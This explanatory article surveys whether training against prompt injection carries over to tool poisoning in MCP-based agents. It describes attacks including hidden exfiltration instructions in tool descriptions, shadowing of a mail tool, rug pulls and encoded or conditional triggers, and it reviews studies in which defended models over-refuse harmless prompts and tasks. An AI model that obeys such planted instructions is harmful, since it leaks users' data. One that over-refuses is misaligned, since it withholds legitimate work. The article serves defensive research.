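# Does training against prompt injection carry over to new kinds of tool poisoning?

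## Poisoned tool descriptions and the training meant to resist them

Tool poisoning is an attack on language-model agents in which someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching the web, reading files or sending mail, by calling tools. Each tool comes with a short description of what it does, which the model reads before deciding what to call. Whoever writes the description can therefore pass instructions to the model, and the user may never find out.

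Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads. Developers have responded with injection-resistant training, which uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to teach a model not to obey instructions from untrusted text. This training works very well against many known attacks, but a training set includes only some styles of attack, and attackers can use others. Researchers disagree about how far the resistance carries over to those other styles, and much of their evidence concerns the text that tools return rather than tool descriptions.

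### How a tool definition reaches the model

Agents usually connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes its three roles. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A server is a process that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server, so the host has a client for each server.

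According to *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the parameters it accepts. One example is `get_weather`, which has a one-line description and a single parameter for the city or zip code. If the model picks this tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request and the server returns the weather in New York. The server therefore supplies both the tool definition (the name, description and parameter list), which the model reads before deciding what to call, and the tool output, which is the text returned after the call.

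Hosts give tool descriptions more authority than tool outputs. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a developer supplies tools to Claude, the API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions. This puts a third party's description close to the text the model should trust most. OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models, places function definitions in the developer message, which outranks the user's message when instructions conflict. Tool outputs rank last. ChatGPT similarly gives the descriptions of MCP tools the developer's level of trust, according to the security analysis *Confused ChatGPT* (2026).

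*Nothing Breaks* (2026) points out that a client has to give the model its tool descriptions, because the model needs them to choose a tool. The paper also reports a test in which the attack was in a tool description and the document the tool returned was clean. The attack succeeded in all 40 runs on each of two models. MCP servers can also send a general "instructions" field, which a client can withhold from the model. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, does withhold it, and the attack failed every time it was placed there.

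The protocol also does not limit what a description may contain. Shen and colleagues point out that a description is free text that nothing in the protocol validates. The same is true of the smaller descriptions attached to individual parameters. The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (a separate, optional field about its behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but this requirement does not cover the description.

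Training models to ignore every instruction in a tool description wouldn't work, because good descriptions are full of instructions. Anthropic advises developers to explain when the model should and should not use a tool, and calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". A model has to follow a weather service's instructions on how to request a forecast, but ignore its instructions on nearly everything else.

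### The naming of the attack

Users usually see much less than the model does. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, a security company, named tool poisoning in *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025), which centres on this gap. They built a tool that appeared to add two numbers, but its description also contained an instruction to read private files on the user's computer, including a secret login key, and pass their contents along in a spare parameter. When they connected the tool to Cursor, the agent complied. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid the stolen key. The specification recommends this safeguard, a human who can refuse any tool call, but the dialog showed the user nothing suspicious.

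Their second experiment used two servers, a trusted one with a mail tool and a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a supposed rule about the mail tool, and Cursor's agent sent the user's mail to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient. The two researchers called this shadowing, where an instruction in one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. The malicious tool doesn't have to run for this to work, so it can be missing from the log of actions that the user sees.

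Invariant Labs also gave the name "rug pull" to a server replacing a tool's description after the user has approved it. They compared it to software packages that start out clean in a public index and turn malicious in a later version. MCP supports changes to descriptions because tools have legitimate updates. A server can notify the client that its tool list has changed, and the client then fetches the new one. Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full descriptions and pin each one with a checksum to detect changes.

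The notice established that the attack was possible by demonstrating it in a single client, but it gave no success rates. Later benchmarks such as *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the attack works and on which models. *MCPTox* also found that attack texts written for tool outputs almost never work when pasted into descriptions.

### A weather tool and a mail tool

Suppose a user connects an agent to an attacker's server, which offers a weather forecast, and a legitimate server, which offers a mail tool. The attacker wants the agent to send out advertisements for the weather service. This aim is fairly harmless, but the same mechanics would apply to theft.

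In the plain version, the weather tool's description ends with an order in ordinary English to mail the advertisement to the user's contacts after every forecast. The order probably comes with an excuse, perhaps a licence condition, and a warning in capitals that the tool will fail if the model doesn't comply. This fixed wording, placed around a malicious instruction to make a model obey it, is called the wrapper. An attacker can reuse a wrapper with a different order, or put the same order in a different wrapper.

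The encoded version contains the same order in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols that looks like gibberish to a person skimming the description. A model has to decode the string to find the order, so one that can't is safe regardless of its training against attacks. The foreign-language version puts the order in another language, such as Finnish, at the end of an otherwise English description.

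With a conditional trigger, the instruction in the tool description applies only when, for example, the user asks about Oslo or mentions an invoice. The agent behaves normally in every other conversation, so a quick trial of the tool is unlikely to expose the attack.

In the shadowing version, the weather tool's description instead contains a rule that the mail tool must add the advertisement to the end of every message the user sends. Users are exposed even if they never ask for a forecast, because the agent has loaded both tools' definitions.

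The last case is a change after approval. The user approves a clean description, and a week later the server replaces it with the plain poisoned version. The wording is not new. A model that reads only the current definition can't know that the user approved a different one.

Each of these versions is an example of an attack family, a group of attacks that share a method. Families can overlap. For example, an attacker could write a conditional shadowing instruction in Finnish and add it after approval.

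### What the training rewards

The simplest of the training methods is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer shows the model inputs paired with the answers it should give. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, applied it to prompt injection by splitting each query into a prompt, which the model should obey, and data, which it should only process. Special markers separate the two, and a filter keeps attackers from forging them. Half of the training examples are clean. In the other half, wherever an example has a data part, the researchers add an instruction taken from some unrelated example. Sometimes they simply append it. Sometimes they put a fake reply in front, so that the original task looks finished and a new one seems to begin. In every case the target is the answer to the legitimate prompt. With x for the attacked input and y_w for that answer, training minimises

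$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x),$$

which rewards the model for making the right answer likely. Nothing in the formula refers to the wrong one.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, a project by some of the same researchers, regard that omission as the weak point. A language model can produce so many different outputs that making one of them likelier does little to make any particular other one unlikely. Their remedy is preference optimisation, which trains on triples: the attacked input x, the desired answer y_w, and the undesired answer y_l that obeys the injected instruction. Let g(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer y:

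$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before the training. The loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where β is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the desired answer over the undesired one by a wider margin than the frozen copy does. In the running example, a reply that gives the forecast gains probability and a reply that also sends the advertisement loses it.

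In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used this method at OpenAI to teach the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages first, then the developer's, then the user's, then tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with everything ranked above it. A typical task pairs a simple high-ranking rule, such as answering only "yes" or "no", with a lower-ranking message that tries to get the model to break it. During training, a second model writes that message, testing drafts on the current version of the model being trained and revising them. A short Python program then checks whether the answer kept the rule, so the model is rewarded for obeying the higher-ranking instruction whatever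 form the attack took.

None of these set-ups was built around tool poisoning. StruQ and SecAlign both place their training attacks in the data part of a query, which corresponds to a tool output. The hierarchy is a bigger problem because its original form, as Guo and colleagues describe it, puts tool definitions in the system message, which has the highest priority. A model that had learned only this ranking, and learned it perfectly, would have reason to follow a poisoned description over the user's instructions.

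### Why a lower success rate leaves the question open

Studies in this area often report attack success rate (ASR) and utility. ASR is the share of attacked runs in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses to do anything has an ASR of zero. Studies also measure them differently. StruQ and SecAlign were tested without agents. The injected instruction was usually to print a particular word, and another language model judged utility by comparing answers with a reference model's.

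A low ASR has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned a surface cue, which is a feature of the text, such as a word or its position, that goes with attacks in the training data but doesn't make a text an attack. Or the model may use source discipline, deciding whether to obey an instruction by where it came from and what authority that source has, whatever the wording. The weather-and-mail case calls for source discipline because the weather server has authority over how to request a forecast but none over the user's mail, whether the instruction is in English, Finnish or Base64.

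Training can easily produce the cue in place of the discipline. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the condition formally. Let z be the label of a training example, benign or attack, and φ(x) some surface feature of its text. If

$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z),$$

meaning that the feature carries far more information about the label than the intent behind the text does, then a model can minimise its training loss by relying on the feature. This will often be the case when the attacks in a training set all come from a few templates.

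Suppose one model ignores any sentence in capitals that contains the word "must", and another ignores anything about mail that comes from the weather server. Both score an ASR of zero on plain attacks like those in training, capitals included. More tests of that kind can't distinguish the models, because the cue and the untrusted source always occur together. The experimenter has to separate the cue from the source. One way is to use an attack without the cue, such as the Finnish version, which succeeds only against the first model. Another is to put the cue in a harmless sentence, such as a legitimate note in capitals that the city must be in English, which only the first model wrongly ignores. Li and colleagues ran tests of this second kind on ordinary prompts without tools. A third way is to keep the malicious request the same and move it between channels, as *Same Payload, Different Channel*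 (2026) does with tool text and chat messages.

The most common way to remove the cue is to test the model on a held-out family, a group of related attacks that developers keep out of training. *ToolHazard* (2026) trains a model on three prompt injection strategies and tests it on three others. The gap in performance can be large. StruQ reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 2% or less, but an automatically optimised attack that it had not trained on still succeeded 58% of the time on one model. A held-out family is less informative the more it resembles the training set. If the Finnish attack uses the same English wrapper, including the capitals, a model that relies on capitals will still pass.

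There are three main views of what the training teaches. Li and colleagues argue that supervised defences teach models to react to text that looks like the attacks in their training data, largely regardless of intent. Guo and colleagues and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) argue that well-designed tasks teach a general rule about whose instructions take priority, and that this rule carries over to attacks that were not in the training data. The third view, which underlies *CoER* (2026) and its work on tool outputs, is that a model learns lasting resistance only by training against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defended model's behaviour.

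## The case that training teaches models to recognise familiar attack text

If Li and colleagues are right about supervised defences, a model that always ignores the plain version of the weather-tool attack may still follow the Finnish and Base64 versions. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) similarly argue in *PromptSleuth* that defences tuned on existing datasets overfit to known patterns and fail when attackers try something else.

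### Why a surface cue can be enough

Li and colleagues' condition for learning a cue, I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z), compares two quantities of mutual information. The mutual information between a feature φ(x) and the label z is the amount of uncertainty about the label that goes away when one learns the feature:

$$I(\phi(x); z) = H(z) - H(z \mid \phi(x)).$$

Here H(z) is the uncertainty about whether a text is an attack before observing the feature φ(x), and H(z | φ(x)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the texts are attacks, H(z) is one bit. Words in capitals provide that whole bit if every attack contains one and no benign text does, but they provide no information if they appear equally often in both.

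If every attack in the training set is in capitals and no harmless text is, nothing in the set discourages a model from relying on capitals to identify attacks. Discouraging this would require a harmless text in capitals or an attack without them.

Whether Li and colleagues' condition holds depends on what "intent" means. If it means a harmful purpose, the inequality holds easily for StruQ and SecAlign. Their training attacks are mostly ordinary tasks borrowed from other examples, so harmfulness gives almost no information about which texts are attacks. But if intent means trying to give orders without authority, it always matches the label. It then provides all H(z) of the information about the label, which a surface cue can equal but not exceed.

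However, a cue that is only about as reliable as the real distinction in the training data may be enough, if it is much easier to pick up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, and finds that ease of extraction can outweigh predictive power. Its experiments on real data used image-recognition networks, and its theory shows that this bias is inevitable in a small network with one nonlinear hidden layer. In tool poisoning, a word in capitals is much easier to extract than whether a weather server has any authority over the user's mail.

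### Harmless prompts that defended models reject

Li and colleagues looked for such cues in StruQ and SecAlign versions of two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their prompts involved no tools or attacks, so every rejection was a mistake.

The first test examined position. The researchers put two unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into one prompt. They counted a question as refused whenever they could not extract an answer to it.

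| Model | Defence | Refusals, first question | Refusals, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The StruQ version of Llama 3 got 5% of the second questions right, against 62% for the undefended model. When a prompt contained five questions, the StruQ version of Mistral started dropping answers at the second question and did worse on later ones.

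The 90% for StruQ on Llama 3 is the most striking figure, but it is not the best evidence for a position cue. In the Llama prompts, the second question sat in the slot that these defences reserve for untrusted data. The system message did ask for answers to both questions, so a perfect model would have answered. Still, a model that ignores a question in that slot may be judging by source, which is what the designers wanted. The Mistral prompts have no such slot. Both questions sit together in the user's own instruction, and the defended models still refused the second one 62% and 90% of the time. Respect for a boundary can't explain that, because there was no boundary between the questions. (The word "refusal" is a little strong, since a model that answered one question and stopped would also count.)

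In their second test, Li and colleagues report that words common in attacks, such as "override", raise false refusals by as much as 50%. That increase was for LakeraGuard, a commercial filter that screens prompts before they reach a model. It flagged 9% of ordinary harmless prompts and 59% of harmless prompts with trigger words. Fine-tuning had a much smaller effect. On the same trigger-word prompts, the fine-tuned models' false-alarm rates ranged from 3 percentage points below to 12 points above those of their undefended versions. There were only 113 of these prompts, so the largest increase amounts to 14 prompts, and the SecAlign version of Mistral flagged none. The researchers also had the models say whether each prompt was an injection, which neither StruQ nor SecAlign trains them to do. The test is therefore fairly strong evidence against filters but weak evidence about injection-resistant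 training.

The third test, of unfamiliar topics, provides even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 40% on exams in subjects far from the defences' training data. Averaged over three exams (MMLU, a graduate-level science exam and a mathematics competition), the largest fall was 19 points, from 31.6% to 12.8%, for StruQ on Llama 3. But the researchers did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the models may have become worse at everything. Their finding that the StruQ version of Llama 3 wrote much shorter answers than the original supports this explanation, because shorter answers would hurt its reasoning on any topic.

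This leaves position as the one cue that the experiments on fine-tuned models support well.

### Training without attacks

Another way to test the argument is to keep attack text out of training altogether. If the model still resists attacks, it must have learned something other than what they look like. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind on the boundary between a trusted system message and an untrusted user message, again without tools.

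They began with a pilot on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they fine-tuned on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers then added a sentence telling it to drop its constraints, either to the user's message, where the sentence had no authority, or to the system message, where it did. The original model refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. It was an excellent score against attacks, but the training had made the model less sensitive to where the sentence came from. (*Same Payload, Different Channel* later applied the same design to tool text.)

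For the main experiment, they wrote about 2,300 training examples based on 50 system instructions. Each user message was harmless, but a model could read it as either data or a request. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right output is "Hypothetical", and a model that starts discussing immortality has treated the data as an instruction.

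The tests used real attacks from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick a model. The system message set up a password check, and the attacks tried either to pass the check without the password or to extract the system message. Llama 3 8B improved a great deal after the harmless training, at least on the Gandalf attacks. The researchers then examined what it had learned.

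Researchers noticed that the model would obey a user's request to check some grammar, even when this meant printing "Access Granted". Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the training set's system messages. They swapped the contents of the system and user messages, which should have changed the answers completely, but the answers stayed largely the same. The model was recognising a type of task and treating it as the instruction, whichever message it came in.

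To fix this, they added swapped examples to the training data. In these, the familiar task appears in the user's message and the model has to ignore it. The table gives the share of attacks that Llama 3 handled correctly. The last column is for a different fix, a gap in the position numbering, which the researchers applied to the original examples.

| Attack set | Before training | Harmless examples | With swapped examples | With position gap |
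|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The model trained on swapped examples also had a shortcut. Its score on a simple attack fell from 100% to below 50% when the researchers put a few bland sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the password instruction. Putting the same sentences after the instruction lowered the score much less.

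To check that the meaning of the sentences wasn't responsible, they inserted empty tokens, and then changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place. Both changes had the same effect, which grew with distance. The model treated whatever came closest to the start of the text as the instructions to follow, and gave about equal weight to the rest, including the password instruction and the attack.

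Adding training examples with filler sentences reduced this problem too. But Wang and colleagues expect each new training set to leave some new shortcut, so the patching would never end. They suggest that models use shortcuts because the markers between messages are a weak signal, so they tried to strengthen the signal that separates messages. If the system message ends at position k, their method numbers the first token of the user's message k + 1 + d, with d set to 512 for Llama 3 and 256 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each token's position number then reflects which message it belongs to, while the order within each message stays the same.

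The position gap raised Gemma's extraction score from 70% to 92% and its hijacking score from 37% to 50%. Fine-tuning the markers barely improved Llama 3's scores on the same two sets. The position gap also weakened the start-of-text shortcut in both models, with little loss of performance on ordinary inputs.

The patch did better than the gap on three of the four attack sets for Llama 3 and tied on the fourth. The researchers' case against patching therefore rests on their prediction that new shortcuts will keep appearing. They found two in a row, which is some evidence for that prediction, but not much.

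Both groups found models responding to text according to its position rather than its source. The models that Li and colleagues tested ignored late text, and the one that Wang and colleagues trained obeyed early text. Neither group tested how these habits affect tool poisoning, but hosts such as Anthropic's API put tool definitions in the system prompt, ahead of anything the user writes. Ignoring late text would therefore not protect a model from a poisoned tool description, and obeying early text would make the model more likely to follow it.

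### False alarms and missed attacks

Most of this evidence concerns how models treat harmless text. A false alarm shows that a model relies on a cue, but the model may also have learned the right distinction. In that case, removing that reliance would fix the false alarms without weakening the model's resistance to attacks.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SecAlign, describes a similar case. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with SecAlign-style training sometimes returned a blank reply to an ordinary request. All the training attacks had come at the end of the data in each example, and the model had learned to ignore the last instruction in any message, including the user's. The researchers moved nearly half of the attacks to the beginning.

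They then measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which the attacks arrive in tool outputs. Utility rose from 15.5% to 84.5%, and ASR went from 0% to 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. The original 0% means little, given the blank replies. The 1.9% is more informative because the model had lost the cue and was doing its tasks, yet still resisted nearly all of the attacks. It also resisted instructions in the middle of news articles, where the training had never put any. ASR on those articles fell from 52.9% to zero, which a cue about the beginning or end of the data can't explain.

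*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a follow-up to the paper on surface heuristics, appears to show the opposite, that false alarms and missed attacks go together. In its tests, 68% to 86% of attacks got past the StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3, while at most 22% got past the undefended model. Encoded attacks succeeded most often. These rates don't estimate how often new attacks succeed, because the way the 289 attacks were chosen was bound to make defended models look bad. The researchers chose 160 because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and the other 129 because those attacks had beaten several defences. The set shows that these failures exist, and Li and Zhao say openly that they built it for that purpose.

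Their results on harmless tasks don't have this problem, but they don't fit the shortcut argument neatly either. StruQ and SecAlign agents failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of AgentDojo tasks, before any tool had returned anything. StruQ agents mostly produced tool calls that the software couldn't read, which looks more like a lost skill than a reaction to suspicious text. SecAlign agents mostly refused to use their tools. The 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model failed at the first step only 5% of the time.

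The damage was measured on older models, Llama 3 (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023), and much of it seems to come from early training recipes. When Chen and colleagues applied the *Meta-SecAlign* method to Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.7% and its AgentDojo utility from 89.7% to 87.6%.

Newer models still have some of this problem. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that defended Gemma 4 and Nemotron models held back from legitimate steps that a tool output told them to take, though a different training method largely avoided this. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models internally classify text by its style more than by its role label, and that attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater.

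### On-topic attacks

The best evidence for this view comes from Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), who directly measured the attacks missed by a recent defence, Meta-SecAlign, in *LocalAlign*. They noticed that the attacks in Meta-SecAlign's training data are unrelated to the user's task. For example, the trusted prompt may ask for a true-or-false judgement about a weather forecast (the right answer is "True"), while the injected instruction asks for a multiplication (the answer is 98). A model can learn to ignore the multiplication because it is out of place, without learning who has the right to give instructions.

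Real attackers will often want something closer to the task, such as a recommendation of product 3 instead of product 1. Gong and colleagues tested models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several tasks, including Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. They put the attacks in the documents, and the models used no tools. On Qasper, handwritten attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 45% of the time, and versions adapted to the defence succeeded 56% of the time. These success rates are far above the low single digits reported for the larger Meta-SecAlign model on AgentDojo, although the models and tasks differ as well as the attacks.

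Gong and colleagues then trained on harder examples. For each prompt, they had a model write an injected instruction whose answer would be wrong but close to the right one. For example, one instruction asks whether the forecast suggests rain, which gives "False". They gave the closest cases more weight in training. This cut the two success rates on Qasper to 7% and 9%.

The result supports the shortcut argument in a way that false alarms can't, because the defence was weak against attacks missing from its training data, and adding them largely fixed the weakness. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tool outputs, where the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model stopped every immediate instruction, while 11.8% of delayed ones succeeded.

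One part of the *LocalAlign* result is evidence against this view. The new training also improved resistance to attacks that a program optimises token by token, which the researchers had left out of training because generating them would have taken nearly 32,000 GPU-hours. If the model had learned only to spot on-topic instructions in ordinary English, strings of odd tokens would probably not have become less effective, so some of what it learned was evidently broader than the examples.

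Tool poisoning is worrying because tool descriptions are supposed to contain instructions. In the shadowing version of the weather attack, the description contains a rule about how the mail tool should format messages. The rule reads like ordinary guidance on using tools, and the result differs from the correct one by a single added line. Gong and colleagues did not test tool definitions, but a model that resists attacks by noticing out-of-place instructions would have very little to notice here.

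## The case that training teaches a rule that carries over to new attacks

A model that followed instructions only from authorized sources would ignore the weather server's rule about the mail tool, even if nothing about the rule looked suspicious. Several groups of researchers argue that training can teach a model to do this if the objective is suitable and the tasks are varied enough that no simpler habit earns the same reward.

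OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that prompt injections work largely because models often give a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. If so, a model that ranks its sources correctly should resist all such attacks, however they are worded. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that training on simple conflicts between instructions brings improvements that "generalize to new attacks and new situations". Its evidence came from IH-Challenge, the dataset by Guo and colleagues.

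### How IH-Challenge sets instructions against each other

Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a procedure for narrowing down the responses a model may give. It starts with the set R₀ of all possible responses and takes the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If S_k is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the k-th role, then that role narrows the allowed set to

$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap S_k.$$

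If no response is in both sets, the allowed set stays as it was.

Suppose the system message demands valid JSON and the user demands plain prose. No response satisfies both, so the user's demand has no effect.

Training on this rule can go wrong in three ways. First, a model may fail a task because it is hard, so the reward measures ability rather than obedience to the right source. Second, the grader can make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the system message asked for a sentiment label in lower case, a lower-ranking message asked for a capital letter, and the model correctly answered "positive", but the language model acting as judge ruled that the attacker had won. Third, a model can score well by refusing anything that looks risky.

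This is why Guo and colleagues chose easy tasks and graded them with a program. The attacking model writes only the lower-ranking message, so the correct grade depends entirely on the higher-ranking one, which the researchers could check in advance. Some tasks contain a single rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, and others combine up to six. In the reading tasks, the model must find a detail, such as the last city named in a message, and print it in a strict format.

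The remaining tasks penalize refusal. The model has to protect a PIN, and the user asks for a made-up PIN for testing, in words that make the request look forbidden. The right response is to help, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything that looks like an attack.

### What GPT-5-Mini gained

Guo and colleagues applied this training to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. They tested it on three sets of held-out attacks against tasks like those in training. In the impersonation set, the attacker disguises the message as a log of system instructions, with invented priority numbers that outrank the real ones. A separate language model, trained to write attacks, produced the automated set. The human set came from an earlier campaign in which people tried to break models. The researchers report significant gains on all three sets.

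Across 16 benchmarks, some close to the training data and some far from it, the model handled an average of 94.1% of attacks correctly, up from 84.1%. When 127 paid testers could keep revising their attacks, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R. The next table gives scores on some of the benchmarks that differ from the training data.

| Benchmark | Where the attack was | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
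|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, against the system message | user message | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, against the developer message | user message | 76% | 91% |
| System–user conflicts | user message | 84% | 95% |
| System–developer conflicts | developer message | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | tool output | 44% | 100% |

The internal test is the most impressive result. Its attacks tried to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm, while the paper's sample training tasks all put the attack in a user message. Resistance seems to have carried over to a different channel and a different kind of harm. The model also got better at following safety policies in its system prompt. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although the dataset leaves out jailbreaks because a short program can't grade them.

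The lack of improvement on conflicts between system and developer is harder to explain, because a model that had learned a general ranking should have improved on every pair of roles. The paper reports gains across all of these evaluations, but its own results include none for this pair.

The formula may not fully explain the 100% result. Under it, a model should reject an instruction in a tool output only when the instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Suppose a user asks for the weather, and the forecast comes back with a request to mail an advertisement to the user's contacts. The two requests don't conflict, so under the formula the model should comply with both. GPT-5-Mini-R resisted attacks of roughly this kind. Either a higher-ranked message in the test ruled them out, or the model distrusted tool outputs more broadly than the formula describes.

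GPT-5-Mini may have had that distrust before it was trained on IH-Challenge. OpenAI routinely trains its models to follow the instruction hierarchy, so GPT-5-Mini had already had some training of this kind. In the system card for GPT-5.2, a later model in the series, OpenAI says that its tests of injection through tool outputs are splits of the training data and therefore do not measure generalisation to new attacks. If GPT-5-Mini was also trained on such injections, IH-Challenge may only have strengthened a distrust it already had. Starting with an undefended model would have made a clearer test.

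### Whether the model simply refuses more

To check for over-refusal, Guo and colleagues changed the higher-ranking instruction so that it no longer conflicted with the request. The system message might now say that the PIN is not a secret. On IH-Challenge tasks, the share of correct responses rose from 79% to 100%. The training included very similar examples, so Tensor Trust is the better check, and there the score fell only from 91% to 90%. The model's better resistance on Tensor Trust therefore didn't come from refusing everything that mentioned a password.

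The researchers then trained another version without the tasks that penalize refusal. Average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, while the average on the two over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A developer who looked only at attack scores would have chosen the worse model. Over-refusal is the kind of shortcut that Li and colleagues warn about, but the comparison also shows that suitable tasks can remove much of it.

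The training made the model somewhat worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate in comparisons with answers from o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder* (2025), which also studies the instruction hierarchy, used reinforcement learning on about 7,000 examples of aligned and conflicting system and user instructions. It reports attack success rates up to 20% lower on jailbreaks and prompt injections outside the training data. Guo and colleagues think this dataset is more likely than theirs to cause over-refusal, and that its attacks are weaker because their text is fixed.

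### Meta-SecAlign and the choice of answers

Meta-SecAlign tries to teach the model a simpler rule, to treat everything in one marked slot as data. Chen and colleagues add an "input" role to the model's message format, and the agent's software has to put all untrusted text there. They build the training examples from a general collection of instructions that involves no tools.

In one example, the user asks for a recipe, and the input contains the word "Omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. Across the training examples, the injected question may come before or after the data, and in a tenth of them a fake reply precedes it. The undefended model writes both answers in the preference pair, the desired one in response to the clean recipe request and the undesired one in response to the yoga question alone. Training then uses SecAlign's preference loss.

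Resistance depended heavily on which model wrote the training answers. When the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same kinds of attack but with answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, ASR on AgentDojo was 7.7%, compared with 1.9% when Llama wrote its own answers and 14.7% with no defence. On InjecAgent, another benchmark with attacks in tool outputs, the figures were 28.5%, 0.5% and 53.8%, in the same order. Chen and colleagues think that using another model's answers diverts the training into imitating that model's style. Since similar attacks in training led to very different resistance in testing, knowing the attack families in a training set isn't enough to predict how far the resistance will carry over.

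Two other findings suggest that the model learned more than a crude surface cue. It resisted attacks in tool outputs even though this training included no tool calls. It could also paraphrase commands without carrying them out, which it could not have done if it had merely learned to skip imperative sentences. It succeeded at this 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

Dhouib and colleagues, a separate group, found the same transfer in a different model. They trained Gemma 4 12B on about 5,000 text-only examples with the Meta-SecAlign recipe, and its attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.1%. Utility also fell, from 84.5% to 77.3%, and they developed their own method, RAISED (October 2026), to try to avoid that loss.

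### RAISED and the goal of invariance

RAISED starts from the idea that an attack should make no difference. Let θ₀ be the undefended model and θ the defended one. Let c be everything the model has read so far in a clean run, and c̃ the same text with an attack somewhere in a tool output. If B(c) is the distribution over how the rest of the run goes, the aim is

$$B_\theta(\tilde{c}) \equiv B_{\theta_0}(c).$$

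The symbol ≡ means that the user's task and the attacker's goal have the same joint chances of success on both sides, so the defended model should behave on attacked text as the original did on clean text. The formula doesn't specify what an attack looks like.

To produce training data, a frozen copy of the model first generates a small simulated world. It writes the world's data, three to six tools as working Python functions, a user request, and a program that checks whether the request has been completed. In a separate call, the same model tries to complete the request with those tools, and the researchers keep only the scenarios where it succeeds. For tasks that change something in the world, the check must also fail before the attempt and pass after it, which excludes tasks that were already done.

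The model then takes the attacker's role. It receives a tool output from the successful run and an attack goal that suits the scenario, but it does not see the user's request. It writes an injection and chooses where in the output to put it. This repeats until there are 10,000 solved scenarios with matching attacks.

Many of these scenarios require the agent to follow guidance in a tool's output. For example, the output may say that a course can't open for enrolment until someone publishes the syllabus. The generator words some of this guidance to resemble an injection, so the model can't rely on wording alone to recognize an attack.

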